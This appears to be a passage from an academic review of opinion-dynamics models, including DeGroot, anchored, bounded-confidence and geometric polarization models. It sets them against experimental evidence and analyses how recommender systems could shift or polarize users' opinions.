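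Some people closed themselves off completely by keeping all 100 units. The estimates imply that a typical participant with an average influence of 25% had about a 15% chance of doing this on the next issue, and one with an average influence of 40% had about a 24% chance. These figures are rough, because the underlying odds ratio of 55 has a standard error of 45. But susceptibility measured on one issue would clearly be an unreliable guide to the same person's susceptibility ten issues later.

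Averages also hide differences in how people respond to others' opinions. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, review experiments in which participants stated opinions over several rounds. Chacoma and Zanette (2015) found that participants most often kept their own opinion, less often compromised, and least often adopted the other person's opinion outright. The choice depended on the difference in confidence between the two people, not on the distance between their opinions. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2016) found a similar mix, and their model predicted how opinions evolved, which is stronger evidence than a fit to weights reported afterwards.

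To see why the mix matters, suppose that half of users keep their opinion, 30% move halfway to a new one and 20% adopt it fully. On average they close 35% of the gap. A simulation that gave every user this average would show everyone moving about a third of the way, even though half did not move and a fifth moved all the way. Davidson and Ye gave all their users the same susceptibility, so differences in susceptibility could not have produced this pattern in their model.

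### Do people average or reason?

Someone who moves toward other people's opinions may be averaging them mechanically or may be working out what those people know. For *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) designed a game to distinguish between these and ran it with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at a selective university in Mexico City.

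Seven players had to guess which of two bags the experimenters had chosen. One held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other held two yellow and five blue. Each player privately saw one ball from the chosen bag, and its colour indicated the correct bag with probability 5/7. In each later round, players saw the past guesses of their neighbours in a network and guessed again, for six rounds on average. They knew the shape of the whole network and earned money for a correct guess.

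Because a guess has only two possible values, the DeGroot player follows the majority of the previous guesses, counting their own as one vote. A Bayesian player infers what each guess reveals and allows for information that neighbours share. The two differ sharply in what the paper calls a clan, a set of people who each have more links inside the set than outside. For example, if three friends are DeGroot players who all know one another and have one outside contact each, and all three guess yellow, each counts three votes for yellow and at most one for blue. They then keep guessing yellow forever, no matter what the outsiders have learned.

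The table shows three situations in which the players' behaviour could differ from Bayesian reasoning. If everyone reasoned as a Bayesian, each figure would be 0%.

| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stuck to a wrong guess that Bayesians would have changed | 95% | 30% |
| A player who could work out what most of the first clues showed still followed the local majority away from it | 95% | 60% |
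| A player reacted to a neighbour whose information they already had | 93% | 61% |

Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated the share of Bayesians by finding the value that made the observed guesses most likely. They allowed for mistakes and estimated the mistake rate from the second round, when both types should follow the majority. About 13% of guesses in that round did not follow it. The estimated share of Bayesians was 10% among the villagers and 50% among the students.

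The villagers' result is fairly secure, and is statistically indistinguishable from a population with no Bayesians. The students' share of Bayesians is much less certain. With a standard error of 0.18, it could be anywhere from about 14% to 86%, and an alternative estimate, which follows individual players instead of whole networks, gives 40% with an even larger error. The contrast between the groups still suggests that the best update rule for a simulation depends on whose behaviour it is meant to represent.

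Other experiments find that people count the same information more than once. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe one by Corazzini and colleagues (2012), in which four connected people estimated the average of their initial clues and could pass on exact numbers. Their final estimates showed the double counting that DeGroot's model predicts. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) cites Enke and Zimmermann (2017), who found that people neglect the overlap between sources even in very simple settings. If this carries over to feeds, ten videos that repeat one news report could move a user almost as much as ten independent reports. The averaging rules assume this too, since they count each showing in full.

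However, the game does not test the anchor. The clan of three friends may never give up its first guess because of the network, even though no member is especially attached to that guess. A researcher who saw only their unchanging guesses could easily mistake this for stubbornness.

### What remains when the influence stops

In all these experiments, people influenced one another, whereas a video can't answer an objection or meet someone halfway. The participants also mostly expressed their opinions as percentages or as guesses about a fact, but few people have a number in mind for their view of immigration. Persuasion experiments are closer to a feed in both respects, because a message influences a person without changing in return, and the topics are often political. Some also measure participants' opinions again weeks later, which directly tests the anchor.

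Once the influence stops, an anchored user loses a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining shift at each step, while a DeGroot user with no other influences keeps the whole shift. The models do not specify how long a step lasts, so this has to be estimated from the follow-up surveys.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had people in Britain discuss political issues with language models that tried to persuade them. When they surveyed participants from the first experiment again a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. If opinions drift back toward a fixed anchor, people lose about 3% of the remaining shift each day and half the original shift in roughly three weeks.

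That rate would limit how far a feed could move a user. If daily recommendations closed 1% of the gap between the user and the content each day, and the anchor pulled back by 3.1%, the user would settle about 24% of the way from the anchor to the content. One conversation with a chatbot is a poor substitute for a daily feed, but follow-up surveys could be used in this way to estimate a rate that simulations have so far assumed.

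A single follow-up can't establish that the anchor is fixed. If the anchor slowly follows the current opinion, the two meet between the old view and the new one, and a share $\varepsilon/(\alpha+\varepsilon)$ of the shift becomes permanent. If 39% of the effect remains after one month, a fixed anchor predicts 15% after two months and less than 1% after six, while a moving anchor could leave the figure near 39% indefinitely. Researchers would need at least two widely spaced follow-ups to distinguish a fixed anchor from a moving one.

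Other studies suggest that no single rate fits every case. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect had not noticeably faded two months later. That persistence is consistent with DeGroot's model, or with people having learned something. But Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) found that television advertisements in a Texas election campaign had strong but short-lived effects on voters' preferences. The same population could presumably show both patterns, so the strength of the anchor probably depends on the belief and the kind of message as well as the person.

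Fading does not prove that people are anchored to their initial opinions either, because they return to friends who never saw the message. Suppose a recommender moves Anna from 0.2 to 0.6 and then stops, while Ben stays at 0.2, and neither has an anchor. If they repeatedly average their opinions, with Anna giving 60% of the weight to her own and 40% to Ben's, and Ben weighing the two equally, they will converge at about 0.42. Anna loses about 44% of her shift, which in a follow-up survey of her alone would look like a return toward her innate opinion.

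## Users who ignore content too far from their own view

A connected group that follows DeGroot's model nearly always ends in agreement. The psychologist Robert Abelson complained in 1964 that a very broad class of models had this outcome, although studies of real communities often found two opposed camps. The Friedkin–Johnsen model preserves disagreement by tying people to their initial opinions. Bounded-confidence models preserve it by letting people ignore any view too far from their own. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) reports that two research groups presented such models independently in 2000.

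In the version from *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000), two randomly chosen people meet in each round. If their opinions differ by less than the confidence bound $d$, each moves the same fraction of the way toward the other, at most half. Otherwise neither moves. With a bound of 0.2, people at 0.3 and 0.4 can both move to 0.35, while people at 0.3 and 0.6 keep their opinions. Deffuant and colleagues suggest that people so far apart don't bother to talk, perhaps because they fail to understand each other, have conflicting interests or feel social pressure.

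In the version from *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002), everyone updates at the same time. Each person adopts the unweighted average of all opinions within the bound, including their own.

### How clusters form

Suppose six people start evenly spaced along the scale and follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule with a bound of 0.2. Each person takes their immediate neighbours' views into account, so a chain of influence connects the whole group.

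| After round | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A and F hear other opinions from one side only, so they move inward first. After four rounds, A is close enough for C to listen to, so C now hears two people on one side and only D on the other. This pulls C away from the centre, and the same happens to D. The gap between them grows to 0.24, and from then on nobody listens across it. If these people averaged with fixed weights, they would all end up at 0.5.

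Hegselmann and Krause show that once opinions split into groups too far apart to influence each other, the split is permanent. They ran single simulations with 625 random opinions, in which people listened only to those whose opinions differed from their own by no more than a fixed bound. A bound of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, 0.15 left two camps and 0.25 produced consensus. When people could listen further to the right than to the left, the whole group drifted to the right. In the version where people interact in random pairs, Deffuant and colleagues estimate that at most about $1/(2d)$ large clusters survive, where $d$ is the bound, because neighbouring clusters have to be at least $2d$ apart.

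### Leading a user step by step

A recommender can take the place of the other people. If it shows an item at position $u$ to a user with opinion $x$, the update rule becomes

$$x(t+1) = \begin{cases} x(t) + \gamma\,\big(u - x(t)\big) & \text{if } |u - x(t)| \le d \\ x(t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $d = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, a user at 0 never responds to an item at 1, however often the recommender shows it. But if the recommender always shows an item 0.2 ahead of the user's current opinion, each item moves the user by 0.02, and the user reaches 0.8 after 40 items. The item at 1 is then close enough for the user to respond to it.

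Without a bound, repeating the item at 1 would move the user past 0.8 in 16 showings. The bound therefore slows steering but doesn't limit how far it can go. Each item moves the user by at most $\gamma d$, so halving the bound doubles the number of items needed to move the user the same distance. If the bound is unknown, a recommender can cautiously place each item only 0.1 ahead of the user, which takes 80 items instead of 40.

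Gaps in the catalogue can stop this process. If the available positions are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on, the user at 0 ignores everything except the item they already agree with. Even a spacing of 0.2 is too wide, because the user gets ever closer to the item at 0.2 without reaching it, so the item at 0.4 stays out of range. With a spacing of 0.15, the user comes within range of the item at 0.3 after 11 showings of the item at 0.15.

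The bound also changes the effect of random recommendations. Under the linear rule, they pull everyone toward the average of the catalogue. With a bound of 0.2 and items spread evenly from 0 to 1, a user at 0 drifts only to about 0.2, where the items close enough to influence them are split evenly between the two sides. A user in the middle has no average drift, but chance typically leaves them about 0.2 from where they started after 1,000 random items.

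### Adding an anchor

A user who is also attached to an innate opinion $x(0)$, with weight $\alpha$, moves back toward it in every round. Under the best possible sequence of items, the update is

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + \gamma d - \alpha\,\big(x(t) - x(0)\big)$$

The push from each item is always $\gamma d$, while the pull of the anchor grows with the distance travelled. They balance when

$$x - x(0) = \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\,d$$

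With $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$ and a bound of 0.2, the user stops after moving 0.2, even though the recommender keeps placing items further ahead. The table shows the largest possible shift for a user who starts at 0 when the furthest item is at 1 and $\gamma = 0.1$.

| Weight on innate opinion, α | Greatest shift with a bound of 0.2 | Greatest shift without a bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
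| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Gradual steering therefore matters only if users have both a bound and a weak anchor. Without a bound, showing the target directly works better, and a strong anchor soon keeps gradual steering from moving users any further. At the daily rates in the earlier example, which was based on the chatbot experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a bound of 0.2 would limit the shift to about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 without a bound.

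If the anchor follows the user's current opinion, the limit disappears again. With $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$ and an anchor that moves 1% of the way toward the current opinion each round, leading the user from 0 to 0.8 takes about 350 items.

### A bound without an edge

Under a sharp bound, an item just inside the limit moves the user more than any other, and an item just beyond it has no effect. Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch (2004), in *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme*, consider this psychologically unrealistic. In their smooth version, a person at $x$ who hears an opinion $x'$ moves to

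$$\frac{x + g\,x'}{1+g}, \qquad g = e^{-\left((x-x')/\sigma\right)^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the person's uncertainty. Nearby opinions have almost as much weight as the person's own. As the distance grows, $g$ approaches zero and the person stays in place.

This changes the steering calculation surprisingly little. For a user with $\sigma = 0.2$, the most effective item is about 0.17 ahead of their current view and moves them by 0.06. An item 0.4 ahead moves them by 0.007, and an item 1 ahead moves them too little to matter in any realistic number of showings.

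A wide bound can make moderates more likely to become extreme. Deffuant and colleagues simulated 100 moderates on a scale from −1 to 1, with five very certain extremists at each end. When the moderates had an uncertainty of 0.1, most stayed near the middle. At 0.5, about half went to each extreme, and at 1.2 they all went to the same one. The extremists barely listened to anyone, so the moderates' openness mostly made them easier to pull toward the extremes. People in this model also become more certain when they listen to someone who is certain. A recommender that keeps showing the same position resembles such an extremist because its users' opinions don't affect what it shows.

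### A strong message that backfires

Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, combine smooth rejection of distant content with influence among friends. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and each user's next opinion is

$$x_i(t+1) = a\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-a)\,u_i\,e^{-k\,(u_i-x_i(t))^2}$$

The first term is the DeGroot average, weighted by $a$. The second contains the recommendation $u_i$, multiplied by a factor that falls as the recommendation gets further from the user's opinion. The sensitivity $k$ sets how fast this factor falls.

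The first case is a broadcast, in which everyone constantly receives the same message, and the aim is to bring the group's opinions as close as possible to 1. If the message is mild, the only stable consensus is the message itself. If the message is above a threshold (0.7835 for $k = 4$), a second stable consensus appears, much further from 1.

For a message at 0.9, solving their equation gives a value of about 0.05 for this second consensus. A group that starts in agreement anywhere below about 0.55 ends up there. If everyone starts at 0.4, the message at 0.9 moves them down to about 0.05, whereas a message at 0.7 would have moved them up to 0.7. Grünter and colleagues conclude that more aggressive broadcasts can be counterproductive.

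The result depends on an odd feature of the formula. When the user rejects a message completely, the second term becomes zero, but it keeps its weight of $1-a$ in the average. The user is therefore pulled toward 0, the midpoint of the scale, as if they had received and accepted a message there. To represent a user who simply stays put, the term $u_i e^{-k(u_i-x_i)^2}$ has to become

$$x_i + e^{-k\,(u_i-x_i)^2}\,(u_i-x_i)$$

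The table compares the two versions for a user whose friends share their opinion, with $a = 0.5$, $k = 4$ and a message at 0.9.

| Current opinion | Next opinion in the published formula | Next opinion if rejection means no movement |
|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The published formula moves users at 0.3 and 0.5 in the wrong direction. It also moves the user at −1 halfway to the midpoint, although that user has rejected the message almost entirely.

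The backfire disappears once the model is corrected. Even a very distant message now brings a user slightly closer, so the earlier argument about a DeGroot group with a recommender applies again, and everyone's opinion eventually converges to the message's position, whatever the message's strength.

In the corrected version, a user's starting view still greatly affects how fast they move. A lone user who starts at 0 and keeps receiving the message at 0.9 passes 0.8 after 15 rounds. A lone user who starts at −1 needs about 140,000 rounds, so in practice they never get there.

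### Why the greedy policy is fastest

Grünter and colleagues then let the recommender choose a separate message for each user. Their greedy policy picks the message that moves each user furthest toward the target in the next round. The greedy recommenders in earlier sections maximised ratings or closeness instead.

They prove that planning further ahead cannot get the group to the target sooner than the greedy policy does. Under that policy, a user who is closer to the target now will also be closer after the next message. Friends only pull a user toward their own opinions, so a user who has advanced also helps the others advance. Being ahead in one round therefore never slows the group later, so this recommender, unlike the planner in the debate example, has no reason to accept a smaller gain now.

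The proof still works after the correction, but the best messages change. In the published formula with $k = 4$, the best message for a user at −1 is 0.11. The user rejects it almost completely, and nearly all of their movement comes from the artificial pull toward 0. In the corrected version, the best message is always $1/\sqrt{2k}$ ahead of the user, or 0.35 for $k = 4$, until it reaches the end of the scale. Sixteen such messages move a lone user from −1 past 0.7, which the constant broadcast could hardly do.

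A recommender would need each user's opinion and sensitivity to do this. Grünter and colleagues show that if it has only a range for the sensitivity, designing for the most sensitive user in that range still reaches the target, though more slowly. In their simulations, assuming too little sensitivity could stop the group from reaching the target.

### Does influence fall with distance?

The idea that people disregard distant messages is older than these models. Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out social judgement theory in 1961. It divides the positions on an issue into those a person accepts, those they reject and those they are indifferent to. A message is not very persuasive if it falls among the positions a person rejects, and people who care a lot about an issue reject a wider range of positions. A realistic bound $d$ would therefore differ between topics for the same user, but the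 classic simulations mostly give everyone the same bound.

An experimenter can test for a bound by showing people opinions at various distances from their own and measuring how far their opinions move. The table gives the average movement expected under three assumptions, all with $\gamma = 0.1$. In the last column, each person has a sharp bound, but the bounds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

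| Distance to the other opinion | No bound | Bound of 0.2 for everyone | Bounds spread from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.000 | 0.016 |

The average in the last column rises and falls smoothly even though each person has a sharp cut-off, so a smooth average does not rule out individual cut-offs. A straight line over the whole range is harder to reconcile with cut-offs, because most people would have to keep responding at every distance tested.

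Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*, found a similar rise and fall. They asked 59 people 15 factual questions, showed them another participant's answer and confidence, and let them revise their own answer. They measured distance as the difference between the other participant's answer and the person's first answer, divided by that first answer.

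Someone who had answered 100 would usually ignore an answer between 70 and 130, but often became more confident after seeing it. Influence was strongest when the answers differed by roughly 30% to 110%. In that range, most people compromised if the other person was at least as confident as they were. Above 110%, influence weakened, though most people still compromised with someone much more confident. Overall, people kept their original answer 53% of the time, compromised 43% of the time and adopted the other answer 4% of the time. Those who compromised closed 40% of the gap on average.

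This is weak evidence for a cut-off. Moussaïd and colleagues had few observations at the largest distances and drew no conclusion about them. With positive quantities, a lower answer can differ from the person's own by at most 100%, so the most distant category contains only answers more than twice the person's own. People may have good reason to dismiss such an answer as a mistake, but that reason would not apply to an opposing view on a tax.

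The experiment raises a different problem for gradual steering. If slightly different content mostly confirms what people already think, items just beyond a user's current view may not change it at all. A recommender would then have to choose items that are at least a minimum distance from the user's view, as well as within a maximum. This could be specific to factual estimates, though, since someone who has guessed 100 has little reason to change the guess to 105.

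Experiments on opinions lend more support to a linear effect, in which people move further when the other opinion is further away. In *Is there negative social influence?* (2014), Takács, Flache and Mäs found that this was the strongest and most general effect in their data. They conclude that models may not need a complex non-linear influence function, and cite a 2013 study by Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer with a similar result for factual questions. *An empirical study on micro influence and macro dynamics of opinion formation*, by Mäs, reports an online experiment in which opinions shifted linearly toward the average of other people's. An average is a less demanding test than a single distant message, because it may include some views close to the participant's own.

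In Chacoma and Zanette's experiment, distance did not determine how people responded, which also counts against a bound. But Starnini and colleagues describe a survey experiment on wealth redistribution by Balietti and colleagues (2021) that supports the principle. Participants' opinions converged more with those of a peer to whom they felt close. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache report in *Polarization on Social Media* that people moved toward the opinions they encountered, depending on how ideologically similar they thought the source was. In both studies, the distance that mattered was at least partly the distance between people. A distant view from a trusted source might still persuade, and a simulation that measures only the position of the content would miss this.

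Data from social networks covers far more people but is harder to interpret. *Formal models of opinion formation and their application to real data* (Kozitsin, 2022) analyses 1,660,927 users of an online network. Moderate users tended to follow the average opinion of their friends, and users were less likely to move toward that average when it was too far from their own opinion. Kozitsin interprets the moderates' behaviour as bounded confidence. *Opinion dynamics of online social network users* (Kozitsin, 2023) separates movement toward friends from movement away from them. Both increased with distance, mostly in a straight line or as an inverted U.

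The increase in both is a reason for caution. The second analysis estimates opinions from the information sources users subscribe to. A chance error in an estimate can make a user appear far from their friends, and a later, more accurate estimate then looks like movement toward them. People with unsettled subscriptions could also produce large shifts in both directions without any influence from friends. Kozitsin (2021) offers a flexible model that can reproduce many assumptions about influence and is easy to calibrate on real data. Researchers using it don't have to choose the shape of the curve in advance, but the model cannot by itself separate influence from these other causes.

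Together, the experiments give little support for a sharp bound as narrow as 0.2. If people respond in proportion to distance, showing them the target directly is faster than leading them toward it gradually. But the experiments put the other opinion in front of participants, whereas people using a feed can scroll past it. A user might be open to a distant argument once they read it, but never choose to read one. In a simulation, that reluctance belongs in the choice model, where it has the same effect on steering as the falling click probabilities discussed earlier.

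### Would the bound move with the user?

The route from 0 to 0.8 in 40 steps assumes that the range of acceptable content moves along with the user's opinion. Moussaïd and colleagues make a similar assumption when they simulate 300 rounds of influence with a rule they measured from single responses. Someone who has moved from 0 to 0.2 may still judge content by their original view and keep rejecting anything beyond 0.2.

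An experiment could test this by showing one group 40 messages, each 0.2 ahead of the participant's current opinion, and showing another group the most distant message 40 times. The table shows where participants who start at 0 would finish, with $\gamma = 0.1$ and no anchor.

| Assumption | Gradual sequence | Distant message repeated |
|---|---|---|
| No bound | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Bound of 0.2 around the current opinion | 0.80 | 0.00 |
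| Bound of 0.2 around the initial opinion | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Shuffling the same 40 messages would be a less useful comparison, because the linear rule gives recent messages more weight even without a bound. A sequence that ends with the most distant messages would therefore move people further than a shuffled one.

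## Geometric models in which disliked content repels

In geometric models, content that users dislike pushes them away from it, whereas a confidence bound makes them ignore content far from their own view. Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced the first of these models in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, using it to study political and advertising campaigns. They based it on biased assimilation, the tendency to judge agreeable evidence less critically than disagreeable evidence, though they acknowledge research in which contact with opposing views made people less polarized.

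The user's preference vector $p$ and the item's vector $q$ both have length 1. Their entries can be negative, which stands for dislike or opposition. When the user sees the item, the preference becomes

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t + \eta\,(p_t\cdot q)\,q}{\lVert p_t + \eta\,(p_t\cdot q)\,q\rVert}$$

The inner product $p_t\cdot q$ ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how much the user likes the item. The parameter $\eta$ sets the strength of the item's influence. Dividing the new vector by its length brings it back to length 1.

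Suppose the entries stand for cooking and politics, $\eta = 0.1$, and a user at (0.6, 0.8) watches a cooking lesson at (1, 0). The inner product is 0.6, so the rule adds 0.06 to the first entry, which gives (0.66, 0.80), then rescales the result to (0.64, 0.77). A user at (−0.6, 0.8), who dislikes cooking, moves to (−0.64, 0.77) after the same lesson. Both users lose some interest in politics because the length is fixed. Hązła and colleagues interpret the length as a budget of importance that each person divides among topics. The fixed length also caps the value of any item at 1, which affects whether steering is worthwhile.

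### How fast a user moves

The update multiplies the part of the preference that lies along the item by $1+\eta$ and leaves the part at right angles to it alone. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between the preference and the item, each showing therefore divides $\tan\theta_t$ by $1+\eta$. In terms of the inner product $c_t = p_t\cdot q$, this means

$$\frac{1}{c_t^2} - 1 = (1+\eta)^{-2t}\left(\frac{1}{c_0^2} - 1\right)$$

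| Showings of the same item, with η = 0.1 | User who starts at 0.1 | User who starts at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 20 | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| 32 | 0.90 | −0.90 |

Dean and Morgenstern apply this rule to personalised recommendations and derive the same formula. They write the exponent as $-t$ in their proposition but derive $-2t$ in the proof, which agrees with the calculation above. With $-t$, the two users would need 64 showings instead of 32.

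Movement is slow at first because the push is proportional to how much the user likes or dislikes the item. Each tenfold reduction in the initial inner product adds about 24 showings, and a user who is exactly neutral never moves. Under the linear drift rule, by contrast, the items least like a user's tastes move the user furthest.

### An item and its opposite

Replacing $q$ with $-q$ reverses the sign of both the inner product and the item, and the two reversals cancel:

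$$\big(p\cdot(-q)\big)(-q) = (p\cdot q)\,q$$

An item and its exact opposite therefore have the same effect on the user. If $q$ argues for higher taxes and more immigration, $-q$ argues for lower taxes and less immigration. A user who mildly agrees with $q$ moves toward $q$ after seeing either item, because they like $q$ and are repelled by $-q$.

Hązła and colleagues concede that this might look like a cynical assumption about human nature. They defend it with an experiment in which social media users who followed accounts with opposing views often became more extreme. They also point out that the symmetry holds only if every entry is reversed, so an item for higher taxes and less immigration would have a different effect. Still, a simulation with this rule can't test whether showing people the other side makes them more moderate, because the formula rules out that result for exact opposites.

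The rule also makes direct persuasion impossible, because repeating a message to someone who dislikes it strengthens the dislike. Hązła and colleagues reply that most persuasion is indirect, with people arguing that one thing is good because it resembles something the listener already likes.

This indirect route can be quick. With $\eta = 0.1$, an item has the most effect when it is about 46° from the user's preference, turning the preference by 2.7°. Suppose the catalogue has an item in every direction, and a user's inner product with the target is −0.1. Eighteen items, each 46° from the user's current preference in the direction of the target, bring the user to within 47° of the target. Nine showings of the target then raise the inner product to 0.9. The total is 27 showings, compared with the 32 direct showings needed for a user who mildly liked the target from the start.

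A broadcaster who shows everyone the same content can lead many people to a target opinion at once. Hązła and colleagues prove that, whatever the target, the most people the broadcaster can win over is the largest number whose opinions fit in one open hemisphere. The broadcaster first repeats a message that all of them at least mildly like until their opinions gather around it, then leads them to the target together. Two people with exactly opposite opinions stay opposite after any shared message, so the broadcaster can never win over both.

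If opinions start out spread evenly in all directions, the best hemisphere holds little more than half of a large population, and everyone else ends up at the opposite pole. When there are many topics, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a hemisphere with much more than half the people, even if one contains nearly all of them, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

### Polarization as a by-product of selling

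Hązła and colleagues also show how an advertiser could polarize people without intending to. In their example, two people have no opinion about a new product, and the inner product of their opinions on other issues is −0.5. The advertiser sends one message, which can link the product to those issues, and $\eta$ is 1.

| | Message that works best for both people | Message that works best for one person |
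|---|---|---|
| First person's opinion of the product | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Second person's opinion of the product | 0.22 | −0.21 |
| Inner product of the two people's opinions | −0.13 | −0.63 |

If people buy the product when their opinion of it exceeds 0.3, only the second message leads to any sales, and it moves the two people's opinions apart. If the threshold is 0.2, the first message leads both people to buy and brings their opinions closer together. Repulsion makes the polarizing message possible, but whether the advertiser has a reason to send it depends on the buying threshold.

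### When everyone sees the same random items

Polarization can also happen without any strategy. Hązła and colleagues prove that if all users see the same sequence of items, drawn uniformly from all directions, any two users' preferences become either identical or exactly opposite in the long run, with probability 1. This holds for every $\eta$ above zero and for two or more topics. *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* (Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2021) describes the result as limited to two topics because it discusses an earlier version of Hązła and colleagues' paper.

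Two users whose preferences start 60° apart, with $\eta = 0.1$, illustrate why this happens. An item halfway between them attracts both and reduces the angle to 55°. An item at right angles to that one, in the same plane, attracts one user and repels the other, which widens the angle to 65°. Over all item directions, these changes average to zero, so the expected angle stays at 60°. But the actual angle keeps fluctuating and can settle only at 0° or 180°, where shared items no longer change it. For the average to remain 60°, the users must have a one in three chance of ending up opposed.

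Each new item moves both groups, so they never settle, but they remain opposite each other. If a user's initial preference is as likely to be $p$ as $-p$, each group will probably contain about half of a large population.

Uniformly random items are a strong assumption, because no real catalogue covers every direction equally. Gaitonde and colleagues relax this assumption for a variant in which only the sign of the inner product matters, so an item the user barely likes pulls as strongly as a favourite. In that model, users polarize for any number of topics, as long as the probability of drawing an item from any set of directions is within constant factors of its probability under the uniform distribution.

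Under the original rule, how users polarize can depend strongly on the catalogue. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that if all items are at right angles, as when each covers only one topic, users polarize only in a weaker sense. At any late time they are very likely to be close to polarized, but they almost surely never settle in that state.

For example, in a catalogue with one cooking video (1, 0) and one politics video (0, 1), each showing of the cooking video multiplies the ratio of a user's cooking entry to their politics entry by $1+\eta$, and each showing of the politics video divides it by $1+\eta$. Whenever the two videos have appeared equally often, every user is back where they started. After 1,000 random showings, one video will typically be ahead by about 25 showings, which changes the ratio by a factor of 11 if $\eta = 0.1$. Every user then cares almost entirely about that video's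 topic, whether they like or dislike it. But a random sequence keeps returning to an even count, and each time it does, all the original differences between users reappear.

Two competing campaigns can also concentrate opinions. In a model by Hązła and colleagues, everyone receives the same message in each round, chosen at random from two fixed messages. If the messages have a positive inner product, almost every user ends up in the region between them or in its mirror image. If the inner product is above $1/\sqrt{2+\eta}$, which is 0.69 for $\eta = 0.1$, users within each region also converge on the same preference. Simulations suggest that this happens for smaller positive values too, but Hązła and colleagues do not prove it.

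### When people influence one another

In the results so far, people all react to the same content and ignore each other. Gaitonde and colleagues add social influence in their party model. A random issue divides people into two sides, and each person moves toward the people on their own side and away from those on the other. The group polarizes if influence can pass from any person to any other, directly or through other people, and if the issues' directions are drawn nearly uniformly at random.

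*Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange* (Alidou, Baligács and colleagues, 2024) removes the shared issues. In each round, one random person encounters another's opinion and reacts to it as users react to an item. Polarization is certain, for any number of topics, if every reaction has at least some minimum strength. If the reaction shrinks to zero as two people approach neutrality toward each other, as it does in the original rule, the paper proves polarization only for two topics or three people.

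These results also cover rules in which repulsion is weaker than attraction. In 1,000 simulations with 100 people and four topics, Alidou and colleagues made attraction nine times as strong as repulsion, and the population still typically split into two groups of similar size. Evidence that people recoil only slightly from opposing views would therefore not, by itself, change the model's prediction of a split.

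Polarization is harder to prove with three or more topics because a population can divide into clusters that are almost at right angles. Members of different clusters barely affect each other, and members of the same cluster already agree, so nearly all movement stops. *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* (Alidou, Baligács and Hązła, 2025) proves that under the original rule the process always escapes from such states, so the population polarizes for any number of topics and people. The only exception is a population that starts in groups at exactly 90° to each other, because those groups never influence one another.

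The theorem classifies a group whose opinions are all identical as polarized, and a group that starts out in close agreement will reach such a consensus. The theorem does not specify how long the process takes. Its proof requires that any two people can meet, so it does not cover social networks in which most people never interact.

### One user with a personalised feed

None of these theorems applies to a personalised recommender, because it can show different items to each user. Dean and Morgenstern ask how such a recommender would affect a single user whose preferences follow the geometric rule. If the reward is the user's rating, measured by the inner product, they find the problem almost trivial, because the recommender can pick any item the user likes even slightly and repeat it forever.

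The table uses the formula above with $\eta = 0.1$. The loss is the total amount by which ratings fall short of 1, the highest possible rating.

| Initial rating of the repeated item | Showings until the rating reaches 0.9 | Total loss, however long the run | Average rating over 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56 | 42 | 0.958 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 18 | 0.982 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 4.5 | 0.995 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.999 |

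Dean and Morgenstern prove that, for each starting point, the total loss cannot exceed a fixed limit. The limit is very loose, since for an initial rating of 0.1 it is 570, while the actual loss is 18. The 570 uses the constant from their proof, because the one in the proposition is another misprint.

Over a long run, then, ratings are almost useless for judging whether the recommender chose well, because the user comes to love whatever it repeats. The choice still matters in a short run, since an item that starts at 0.1 averages a rating of only 0.16 over its first ten showings.

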